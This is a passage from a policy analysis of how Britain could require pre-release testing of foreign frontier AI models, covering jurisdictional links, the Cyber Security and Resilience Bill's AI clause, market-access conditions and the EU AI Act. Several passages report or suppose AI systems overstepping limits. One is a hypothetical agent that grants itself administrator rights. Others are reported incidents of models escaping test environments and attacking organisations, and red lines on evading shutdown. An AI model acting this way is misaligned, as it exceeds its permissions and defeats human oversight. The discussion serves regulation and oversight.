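| Released only in the United States | No | Only if people in Britain can still use it | Possibly, if the office helps build it |
| Reached through a British product or cloud reseller | Yes, if the Act covers indirect supply | Yes, if there is evidence of serious risk | Possibly, if the office supports the sales |
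| Used only inside the developer | No | Unlikely, unless British staff use it | Possibly, if the office helps build or use it |
| Open-weight | Probably | Yes, if there is evidence of serious risk | Possibly, if the office helps build it |

**Selling online to British users** is the simplest of the five links. A developer that takes subscriptions from people in Leeds offers them a service and treats Britain as a market. Under the data protection wording, even a free chatbot counts as an offer. The Online Safety Act's wording would probably not cover a small developer with a few British subscribers who found it on their own, which seems sensible if the aim is to test frontier models that many people use. But a very capable model with few users could also be dangerous, and the link based on use and risk would cover it.

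**Released only in the United States.** The developer doesn't seek British customers and may block British internet addresses, but people can get round such blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The Act would have to specify whether a reasonable attempt at blocking is enough. If it isn't, a developer could never be sure of staying outside the Act's scope, because a few determined users would always get in.

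In its Clearview ruling, the Upper Tribunal discussed an EU case in which Google had responded to a privacy request by removing links from search results, but only for searches made within the EU. The EU's top court accepted this because the right to have links removed applied only in EU territory. A British duty limited to models available in Britain could work in the same way.

Blocking British users wouldn't prevent all misuse that affects Britain, since a criminal in Ohio could use a US-only model to attack a British hospital. The Online Safety Act's wording wouldn't cover that attack, because it requires both that individuals can use the service in the United Kingdom and that there is a risk to people there. Covering it would require a link based purely on effects in Britain, which would be a much bolder claim of jurisdiction.

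**British products and cloud resellers.** A British bank might build a customer assistant on an American model, or a cloud company might sell access to the model alongside its own services. The developer may have no contract with anyone in Britain, even though people there use its model. If the testing Act applied only to whoever provides the final service, the bank would carry the duty. But the bank couldn't supply a version of the model without safeguards unless the developer helped, and probably couldn't even then.

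The Act could solve this by covering a developer that supplies a model "directly or through another person". Clearview gives some support for covering companies further up the supply chain, since the Upper Tribunal held that one company's processing could be related to another's monitoring. The tribunal also drew on guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators. In one of the board's examples, an American company maintains an app for a Canadian developer. If the app monitors people in the EU, EU law can cover the American company's work too.

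A developer's link with Britain is strongest when it has licensed the model for sale there or knows that its reseller has British customers. The link is weaker if an American software firm builds the model into its own product and later opens a London branch without telling the developer. A fair rule would then apply only once the developer knew, or should have known, about the British supply. Rules for critical suppliers can also cover a developer whose model a British firm relies on, even if the developer has no British customers of its own.

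A testing duty based on users, markets or offers will not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. Parliament might still have a territorial link if researchers in the developer's London office use the model or help to build it, but that link would not be very secure, because the company could withdraw their access. If all the staff and computers are in the United States, the only remaining link is the model's possible effect on Britain.

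Publishing a model's weights on a website that anyone can visit looks like supply to the whole world, including Britain. Under the data protection wording, it makes no difference that the weights are free. A developer might reply that it aimed the release at Americans and merely failed to keep others out, so the table has "probably" under target market for open-weight models. A statute could deal with this by treating publication without effective geographical limits as supply in Britain.

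The timing of a test matters far more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the published copies. A British test after publication might show hospitals and banks what risks to expect, but it couldn't keep the model from anyone. Other people may also alter the weights and publish a new version, so the Act would need a rule for when they count as developers. The duty would be much easier to enforce against British companies that host the weights, but they would seldom know as much about the model as its developer.

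### Google DeepMind and the value of a British office

Google DeepMind is the easy case because, although American-owned, it is based in London. Parliament can regulate its work in Britain whether or not it has British customers. A duty could apply from the start of development and cover models that are never released outside the company.

Using the UK GDPR's wording would reduce the risk that Google would avoid the duty by moving formal control of its models to an American company. A duty on models developed "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in Britain wouldn't depend on which company owned the weights or where the computers were. If researchers in London did substantial work on a model that Google trained in the United States, the duty would still apply, so Google would have to move the researchers abroad as well as formal control to avoid it.

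It is less clear how much a small office should count. American developers use their London offices for different things, and one that only sells subscriptions has little to do with building a model. Courts have nevertheless interpreted such connections broadly in data protection cases. The Upper Tribunal explained that, in a dispute over removing links from search results, Google's search engine came within EU law because Google had an establishment in France. By analogy, a London sales office could bring the models it helps to sell within a testing duty. Applying the same rule to an experimental model that the office has never handled would be hard to justify.

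A British office also works badly as the only link. Clearview had no office there but still held data about people in Britain. A rule that applied only to developers with British offices would exempt companies like Clearview and burden those that employ people in London, some of which might respond by hiring elsewhere. An office is most useful as an additional link, mainly for internal models and for companies whose British staff do real development work.

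### Before there is a British user

All the wording borrowed from online safety and data protection law applies to a service that already has a significant number of British users or offers something to people in Britain. A model in the last weeks of training has no users yet. If the duty began only when British users arrived, testers would receive the model only after release.

Parliament could impose a market-access condition, which would ban the supply of a model in Britain until testing is complete. Of the possible links, this one would regulate conduct abroad the least, because a developer that stayed out of the British market would have no duty to test. The condition would cover online sales and, if the wording were careful, resellers and open-weight releases. It wouldn't cover models used only internally or released only in America. The developer could also choose when to submit the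 model, perhaps months after its American launch, so Britain might test it before British users got it but well after users elsewhere had found its faults.

Another option is to attach the duty to a service, as the Online Safety Act does, rather than to a particular version of its software. A chatbot with millions of British users doesn't lose them when the company replaces the model behind it, so a testing Act could require any developer that already runs such a service in Britain to submit a new model before adding it. The regulator could establish the link from existing customers without guessing about the new model. However, a company entering Britain for the first time would escape the duty unless the testing Act also banned the supply of untested models.

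A duty triggered by intention to supply would start earlier, while the model was still in the developer's laboratory. The developer would have to give access once it planned to offer the model in Britain. Intention would be hard to prove, because a company can truthfully say that it hasn't decided where to launch, and may not decide until the week before. The statute could allow intention to be inferred from objective evidence such as contracts with resellers, marketing plans and past launches. It could also presume that a developer with a large British business intends to supply its next model there, unless the developer tells the regulator otherwise. A developer that did so and later changed its mind would have to allow time for testing before the British launch.

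A testing duty based on intended supply goes further than a ban on supply, because it requires a company in America to act before anything has happened in Britain, and the British launch may never happen. The parallel with competition law still holds as long as the intended supply is real. If the Act only delays supply in Britain, the company can release the model to American customers whenever it likes. The United States would have a much stronger objection if the Act forbade release anywhere until the British test was finished, because Parliament would then be regulating American sales as well.

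A duty triggered by capability alone stretches jurisdiction furthest. It would apply to any model that was trained with more than a set amount of computing power or showed a dangerous ability, regardless of who could use it. Only this option would reliably cover all five situations, including a model that an American company builds and uses entirely in the United States. But the only connection with Britain would be possible harm there, which is the weakest form of the effects ground for jurisdiction.

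Waiting for evidence of danger before requiring a test is also circular, because the test is meant to provide that evidence. A computing threshold avoids this problem, since the developer knows how much computing power it has used, but it is a poor guide to the risk to Britain in particular. The Online Safety Act's phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" is a useful compromise, because a regulator could rely on the developer's own results, or on what the previous version could do, without proving that the new model was dangerous. Keeping the Act's other condition, that people in Britain can use the service, would prevent the duty from covering every capable model in the world.

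The strongest design would probably combine a ban on supplying untested models with an earlier duty on developers that already serve Britain or intend to. Internal models are the difficult case. Parliament could require developers with a substantial British business to report what these models can do, but not to give testers access. That would be easier to defend, but AISI would have to rely on the company's account of its most capable model until the company decided to sell it.

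## Which powers over foreign AI suppliers is Britain already taking?

While MPs and peers argue over a dedicated AI bill, ministers have added a clause about AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. That bill updates the rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals, electricity and drinking water. The clause would let ministers create powers to inspect and test after certain AI failures, and at least one critic thinks those powers could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world.

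The Bill is not yet law, and its text is not final. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The government tabled the AI clause on 19 October 2026, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' own amendments on 7 December.

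The AI clause is unlikely to divide the two Houses, because the government wrote it. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Lords also defeated the government twice in October. Those votes, which called for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security, are more likely to cause disagreement.

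### Who the Bill regulates

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require certain organisations to secure their systems and report serious incidents. The amended rules would cover operators of essential services, including large data centres, and providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. They would also cover managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers", which regulators would designate individually because a regulated organisation depends on them.

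*The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the Bill applies to the types of company it adds if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. Online safety and data protection law apply on a similar basis. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing in Britain, so the rules can apply to them for that service, though not because they develop AI models.

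Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Business Quarter, they would also have to report significant security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. The government could learn a good deal from these reports about how AI fails inside a power company, but only after the failure, and mostly from the company that used the model.

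### The amendments that ministers rejected

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tried to bring AI developers into the Bill directly. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers proposals up to 21 August, includes one of her amendments that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill regulates. In her explanatory note, she said it was meant to establish whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots, which the Bill's wording left unclear.

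Another of her amendments would have required AISI to assess and approve any AI product that counted as a regulated digital service before anyone made it available in the United Kingdom. The product would have had to be shown to be incapable of crossing any of a list of "red lines". These included evading human oversight or shutdown, carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and helping hostile groups develop biological weapons for such attacks.

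This amendment came closer than any other proposal for the Bill to a testing duty on frontier developers, but perhaps no developer could have met its standard. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested, so a strict reading of "not capable" might have kept all the leading models out of Britain. The amendment would also have turned AISI from an adviser into a licensing authority.

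Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, also proposed "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Companies would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and hold regular exercises. Failure to do so could have led to two years in prison. The proposal applied to anyone who deployed an AI system on a substantial scale, including by making it available to large numbers of people in Britain, which would have covered an American company running its own chatbot. But the amendment's practical remedies were closing premises and switching off systems, which British officials could do only in Britain.

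In September, ministers rejected the attempt to bring AI developers directly under the Bill. But on 12 October, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". The examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and properly investigating AI incidents. The government tabled its own clause seven days later.

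### How the AI clause would work

The clause lets ministers make regulations, which are detailed laws written under the authority of an Act. It imposes no duties itself. Parliament can usually accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

The regulations could provide for an investigation when a system has been compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. They could grant powers to inspect, carry out or require tests, interview people and impose penalties. These powers would apply to a "regulated person". The clause leaves important definitions to the regulations, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government will consult industry on them.

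Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent gives itself administrator rights that nobody approved. Investigators could inspect the agent's records, interview the engineers who set it up, and run it in a copy of the company's network to see whether it did so again. They would need only the possibility that the company had lost control of the agent, not proof. This is sensible, because the investigation is meant to find the cause.

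But the investigation can begin only after a compromise, so the clause does not provide for pre-release testing. It would not obviously cover deliberate misuse either. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and it does, the agent is still under its user's control. Ministers could try to define "loss of control" to include a developer losing control of its safeguards, though that would stretch the words. The clause would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon without compromising any computer system. Both kinds of misuse are among the main reasons for testing frontier models before release.

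Leaving so much to regulations also gives ministers a lot of discretion. Smith (2026) objected in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, so Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, even though the regulations will need further work and consultation. Peers had already worried about similar powers elsewhere in the Bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes Clement-Jones's amendment to remove a minister's power to change, by regulations, how Parliament scrutinises the Bill's codes of practice.

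### Could the clause cover an American developer?

Smith argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", with very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and make them test their own models. Smith writes that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill as a critical supplier, even if the model was open-weight. The government's factsheet of 3 November, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, describes a much narrower regime for operators of essential and digital services.

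These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Smith describes what ministers might do with the power and the factsheet describes what they plan to do. A factsheet does not bind a later government. But Smith's reading depends on the rules for designating critical suppliers, which exclude many developers.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as the government introduced it, would let regulators designate critical suppliers. To be designated, a company must supply goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be able to disrupt the organisation's service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK. In a February committee debate, reproduced in Parallel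 Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan presented designation as a way to cover smaller providers that the Bill's size thresholds would miss.

A developer could meet these conditions if it sold model access directly to an electricity network that used the model to balance supply and demand. It would not meet them merely because the network's staff drafted emails with the developer's chatbot, since the electricity supply would continue if the chatbot failed. If the network bought access through a cloud company, the direct supplier would probably be the cloud company rather than the developer.

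Open-weight models fit the critical supplier category even less well. An electricity network that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may have no dealings with the developer, and its copy would keep working if the developer's systems failed. Smith's suggestion that the developer of an open-weight model could become a critical supplier therefore seems wrong in the ordinary case, though a developer that also sold support or hosting might qualify.

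Designation alone would also not be enough, because the regulations under the AI clause would have to treat a critical supplier as a "regulated person" for these investigations. The factsheet gives no sign that ministers intend this. If the regulations did so, a developer that refused to cooperate could face a serious penalty. ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a briefing from the aerospace and defence trade body, describes fines for critical suppliers based on annual turnover, with a maximum of £17m. The Bill as introduced went further, allowing fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover where that exceeded £17m.

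The clause could therefore apply to some American developers, but only through the services they provide to Britain. Google and Microsoft are the most exposed, because they both develop models and sell regulated cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic would be exposed if a regulator designated them or if their services counted as cloud computing, a question Kidron's amendment did not settle. A developer with no direct British customers is unlikely to be affected.

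An American company could also challenge the regulations in court, where British judges can quash any that exceed the powers in the Act. It could argue that Parliament is presumed not to intend to regulate conduct abroad, so ministers needed clearer authority to investigate its laboratories in California. This argument would be weak if the company had sold its model directly to a British power network, but much stronger if the model had arrived through two resellers.

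The evidence available to investigators would also depend on whether the regulations covered the developer. A water company can hand over its agent's records and the instructions and permissions it gave the agent, but it doesn't have a closed model's weights or a version without safeguards. If investigators could get evidence only from British operators, they could learn how an agent had gone wrong in one network, but they would struggle to find out whether the model was likely to do the same elsewhere.

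Britain might at least be able to share its findings with the United States. According to Telecompaper, the government's October proposals would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American agencies with better access to the developer could then follow up on a British finding.

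### Ordering British firms to stop buying

In August 2026 the government proposed a separate power over foreign suppliers that avoids most of these difficulties. It would let ministers direct British firms in critical sectors to stop buying from a named supplier. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) described it as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors, and *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) linked it to the growing number of attacks through supply chains.

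The direction would bind the buyer, which is in Britain and already answers to a British regulator. The supplier would not have to obey it or disclose anything, but it would lose the business. Britain has done this before and did not need the cooperation of the supplier or its government. In 2022 ministers used telecoms security law to order 35 network operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

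Ministers would also have milder options. ADS Group says the Bill would let them respond to national security threats by instructing regulated organisations to isolate high-risk systems or improve their monitoring. A minister could presumably tell hospitals to disconnect a particular AI agent from their networks but still let them buy other products from the same company.

None of these powers allows the government to test a model. A minister could try to use the threat of a direction as leverage, by warning a developer that power companies and hospitals would have to drop its model unless AISI got access. But declining a test is not in itself evidence that a product threatens national security, and a court might quash a direction that ministers had really made for another purpose. A direction would also leave everyone outside the critical sectors free to keep using the model.

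Carrying out the threat would also harm Britain. In his October statement, Narayan said that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension of the work. A government that relies on frontier models to defend its own systems will hesitate to cut critical services off from their developers. The threat of a ban is more believable against a supplier that Britain could easily replace, or one with links to a hostile state, than against the leading American developers.

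### Permission to test for child abuse imagery

The Crime and Policing legislation deals with a different obstacle, which is that some safety tests are illegal. Making or possessing indecent images of children is a crime in Britain, even if an AI model generated them. A tester who checks whether a model will produce such images could therefore commit an offence if it does.

In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise certain bodies to carry out such tests under strict conditions. These could include AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent.

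The provisions permit testing but do not require it. They protect authorised testers from prosecution, and a developer can choose not to run the tests, or refuse to help an outsider run them, without breaching the provisions. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory for developers.

An authorised tester in Britain could test a closed American model through an ordinary account, but the developer could close the account or decline to supply a version without safeguards. Authorisation is more useful for open-weight image generators, which a tester can examine without the developer's help.

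## Could Britain make testing a condition of access to its market?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers investigate some AI failures and steer British firms away from risky suppliers, but it would not stop a developer from selling an untested model in Britain, as a market-access condition would. Britain already sets such conditions for medicines and cars, which must meet its requirements before anyone may sell them. Officials can check a car when it arrives at a port or is registered for British number plates, but they have no similar opportunity to check a model that runs on a server in Virginia.

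### How the condition would work

The Act would forbid developers to supply a frontier model to people in Britain, directly or through another company, until the regulator had confirmed that the model had been tested. Because that ban would apply mostly to foreign companies, Parliament would probably also ban British businesses from reselling an untested model or building it into their products. Punishing individuals who found a way to use an untested model would achieve little.

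Parliament would also have to decide whether a model must pass the tests or only undergo them. If it only has to be tested, AISI sees the model and can warn the government, but the developer may sell it whatever the tests found. If it has to pass, the regulator becomes a licensing authority and faces the same problem as Baroness Kidron's amendment, which is that no test can prove a model safe. A workable compromise would allow the sale after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the regulator gave written reasons for a longer hold. AISI has limited staff, so without a deadline a queue could keep a model out of Britain even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

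A bank or cloud company needs to know whether it may use a model, but the developer would hold the proof of testing. The simplest solution is a public register of tested models. Each entry would have to identify a particular version, since a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the product's name. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, would identify the version exactly. But only someone with the weights can compute it, so for a closed model the regulator would depend on the developer's declaration and a penalty for lying. The fingerprint also changes after trivial retraining, and it doesn't cover filters that run separately from the model. The Act would therefore need a rule on how large a change requires a new test.

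### Points of control in Britain

The regulator could give orders to the British businesses and intermediaries through which the model reaches its users, even though it could not switch off a server in Virginia.

| Point of control | What the law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Use only models on the register | Consumers, staff with personal accounts, and models hidden inside other software |
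| Cloud resellers | Withhold untested models from British accounts | The developer's own sales, and accounts that a multinational opens abroad |
| App stores | Remove the app from the British store | Websites, and apps already on people's phones |
| Payment firms | Stop taking British subscriptions | Free use, foreign cards and bills that companies settle by other means |
| Public procurement | Demand proof of testing in government contracts | Everyone outside the public sector |
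| UK representative | Accept legal notices and keep the proof of testing | The model itself, which the representative does not control |

Business customers and cloud resellers are probably the most useful of these. They have premises and regulators in Britain, and they can check a register before they sign a contract. As Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out, British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so these two groups would cover a good deal of commercial use.

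App stores and payment firms would be less precise ways to enforce a testing duty. A developer can change the model behind an app without updating the app, so Apple would not know the model had changed. Parliament has used such intermediaries before, though mainly as a last resort. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, app stores or internet providers to stop helping a service that breaks the rules.

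Ministers could start by making testing a condition of government contracts, which needs no new Act. They could also ask for things that would be hard to obtain by statute, such as a version of the model without its safeguards, because the developer would be agreeing to provide them in return for the business. But the developer could decline the contract, and the public sector is only one customer.

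Requiring developers to appoint a UK representative would mainly give the regulator a contact in Britain, which avoids disputes about whether a notice reached the company. The UK GDPR already requires many foreign companies without a British base to appoint a representative. But the representative might be a small firm that only receives mail and has no access to the model. Parliament could make the representative liable for the developer's fines, but few firms would then take the job without a large guarantee.

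Private networks weaken all the online controls. Individuals can use them to get round a block, and a multinational's internal network can have the same effect without anyone trying to evade the law. An American bank might license a model in New York and let its London traders use it over the bank's own network, where encryption would hide the traffic's contents from a British internet provider. A ban on business use could cover the London branch, but to enforce it the regulator would have to find out what the traders were using.

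Downloaded weights are even harder to regulate, because there is no seller to fine or subscription to block. Britain could ban companies from using an untested open-weight model and British websites from hosting it. Most companies would obey, but criminal gangs would not.

The condition would therefore be a poor way to keep a dangerous model from people who want to misuse it. But it would still give the developer a reason to submit the model for testing, even if a few thousand people got round the ban, because the developer would lose a lot of business if banks and hospitals couldn't buy the model.

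### The EU's AI Act

The closest working example is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 2 applies it to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps technical documents for the regulators and answers their requests. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulators.

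The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 55, developers must test their own models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts, and demand the access it needs. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

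A developer can be fined just for refusing access for an evaluation. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web.

The Act does not make official testing a condition of sale, however. A developer can release a model in the EU first, and the Commission may examine it later. The closest equivalent is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it finds that the developer appears to have broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A British market-access condition would reverse this arrangement by keeping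 a model off the market until testers had examined it.

The same regulation is more useful as a drafting template. Under it, access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. The regulation doesn't expressly mention a version of the model without safeguards, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a model's refusal to answer any dangerous question would seem to be one. A British Act could copy most of this and mention that version explicitly.

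### What the EU has done with its powers

The powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules cover risks that AISI also studies, including cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

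The Commission's first reported use of the powers was to send selected developers requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests also covered external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

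OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because of two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but officials thought them insufficient and sent formal requests.

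On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not forced either company to open a model for evaluation. It can do so before opening formal proceedings, because the July regulation lets it use its investigative powers at that stage.

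Staffing may be part of the explanation. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. They have to deal with every major developer in the world, and a legal right to examine model weights is of little use without people who know what to look for.

A legal argument could also defeat the Commission's investigations. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether this covers a model that escapes from a test. The exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data, which fits an accidental break-in poorly. If the escaped models were unreleased, the companies have a respectable defence.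 People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That approach seems more promising if the company later sold the model in the EU, because the duty to assess risk would then apply to a product on the market.

British drafters should be careful about copying this exemption. It covers the period before release, which is when pre-release testing happens, so a developer could cite it to refuse testers access until launch day. A British Act could still exempt ordinary research if it required any developer planning to sell a model in Britain to give testers access before the sale.

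Much of the AI Act would work in a smaller market such as Britain, including the rule on foreign developers, the requirement to appoint a representative, the terms of access and the power to order a withdrawal. But Britain would have less leverage, because the EU has roughly 450 million people, more than six times Britain's population. A developer that would never give up the EU market might postpone a British launch for a few months, or decline to change a worldwide product to satisfy a British rule. The effect of fines also depends on the size of the market, though the Act sets them as a share of worldwide turnover. A developer takes such a fine seriously only if it wants to stay in the market or has property there that the regulator could seize.

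### What British leverage is worth

An imaginary developer that earns $40bn a year worldwide, 5% of it in Britain, would earn $2bn a year there, or about $5.5m a day. If a test delayed all its British sales by 30 days, the developer would lose about $164m in revenue. A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover, the maximum in British competition law, would be $4bn, about 24 times as much.

The $4bn fine is by far the bigger threat on paper, but it equals two years of British revenue, or eight years of British profit if a quarter of that revenue is profit. A developer that expected to pay that much for staying would do better to leave. Britain could then collect only from what the developer had left behind, such as offices, bank balances and money owed by customers.

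Suppose those assets are worth $300m. If the developer defied Britain and left, it would lose at most that $300m, plus $500m a year in profit from British customers. If Parliament doubled the maximum fine to 20% of turnover, the fine would rise by $4bn on paper, but the developer would lose no more by leaving. If the developer's British business doubled instead, the profit it would lose by leaving would also double. British revenue and assets therefore matter more than the maximum fine.

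It also means that one Act would affect companies very differently. Google and Microsoft have large British businesses besides AI, and Google DeepMind's researchers are in London. A developer with only 0.1% of its sales in Britain, or $40m in this example, might leave to avoid a modest amount of paperwork.

The $164m figure probably exaggerates the cost of a delay, because British customers would normally keep paying for the previous model while they waited. If the new model would raise British sales by a fifth, 30 days without it would cost the developer about $33m. The cost could be higher if some customers moved to a competitor and never returned.

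The sums are much larger if the developer has to delay the launch everywhere. Thirty days of worldwide revenue is about $3.3bn, more than the developer earns in Britain in a year and a half. Because Britain is a small market, a sensible company would delay only the British launch and go ahead elsewhere. To avoid that delay, a British test has to run alongside the developer's own final checks, which requires access several weeks before launch.

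A ban would hurt British companies as well as the developer. They pay $2bn a year for the model in this example because they expect it to be worth more than that to them. They could switch to a competitor's model if it had been tested, but if several developers refused testing together, Britain might give in first.

### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a testing duty on 6 December 2026 mainly because Britain might lose access to frontier models. "The challenge would be if you were to take a regulatory, a legal step", he told the BBC, and Britain lost access as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he called compulsory independent testing before release counter-productive and thought no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to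 make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

This is a firmer position than the government took in the summer, when Narayan declined to rule out legislation, but it may still change. Business Quarter notes that Burnham wants international agreement on technical standards and independent verification, but has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end.

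Reynolds is right that a British law couldn't slow the race between American and Chinese developers. But the purpose of a testing condition would be to set terms for sales in Britain, so this part of his argument doesn't count against it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, makes this reply, and he is right on the legal point. It is still unclear whether developers would accept the terms.

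Elle Smith, the critic of the government's AI clause, raises a security concern. Someone using OpenAI's tools had just discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Defenders without the latest models might find such flaws later than attackers do. Reynolds similarly argues that Britain needs advanced models to deal with the risks they create. Banning the supply of a new model until it has been tested could therefore itself cause harm, unless security teams were allowed to use the model early.

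### How often Britain has had to wait

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the United States with its release in Britain and the EU, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

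Seven per cent of 375 is about 26 releases in eight years. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though EU developers could use it as soon as Americans could. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none in the first five months of 2026 for publicly released models.

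The study contains 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting Britain and the EU separately, and the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. In nine others the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data, and products that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text products. For example, Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in Britain and the EU after its launch elsewhere.

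These figures support Reynolds only in part. Companies do sometimes keep products out of Britain because of its laws, but none of the delays came from a British testing duty, because there has never been one. It is also too early to judge the effect of the EU's AI Act. The researchers found no strong evidence that it had caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the study ended.

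The method is also limited because companies rarely publish their full reasons for a delay, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it. The 7% figure gives minor updates the same weight as major new models and includes both short and long delays. It also depends heavily on Meta, which delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain. Smith cites the figure as evidence that regulatory friction is already delaying British access, which is true of most but not all of the cases.

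Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers attribute this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules applied to language models. If they are right, delays depend on how a regulator behaves as well as on the text of the law. A testing duty with a short deadline and a clear list of required access would probably cause fewer delays than one that left developers unsure what was required. In Euronews (2026), John Lidiard, one of the researchers, urges policymakers to be "calibrated" to the risk of delay.

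### The risk to voluntary access

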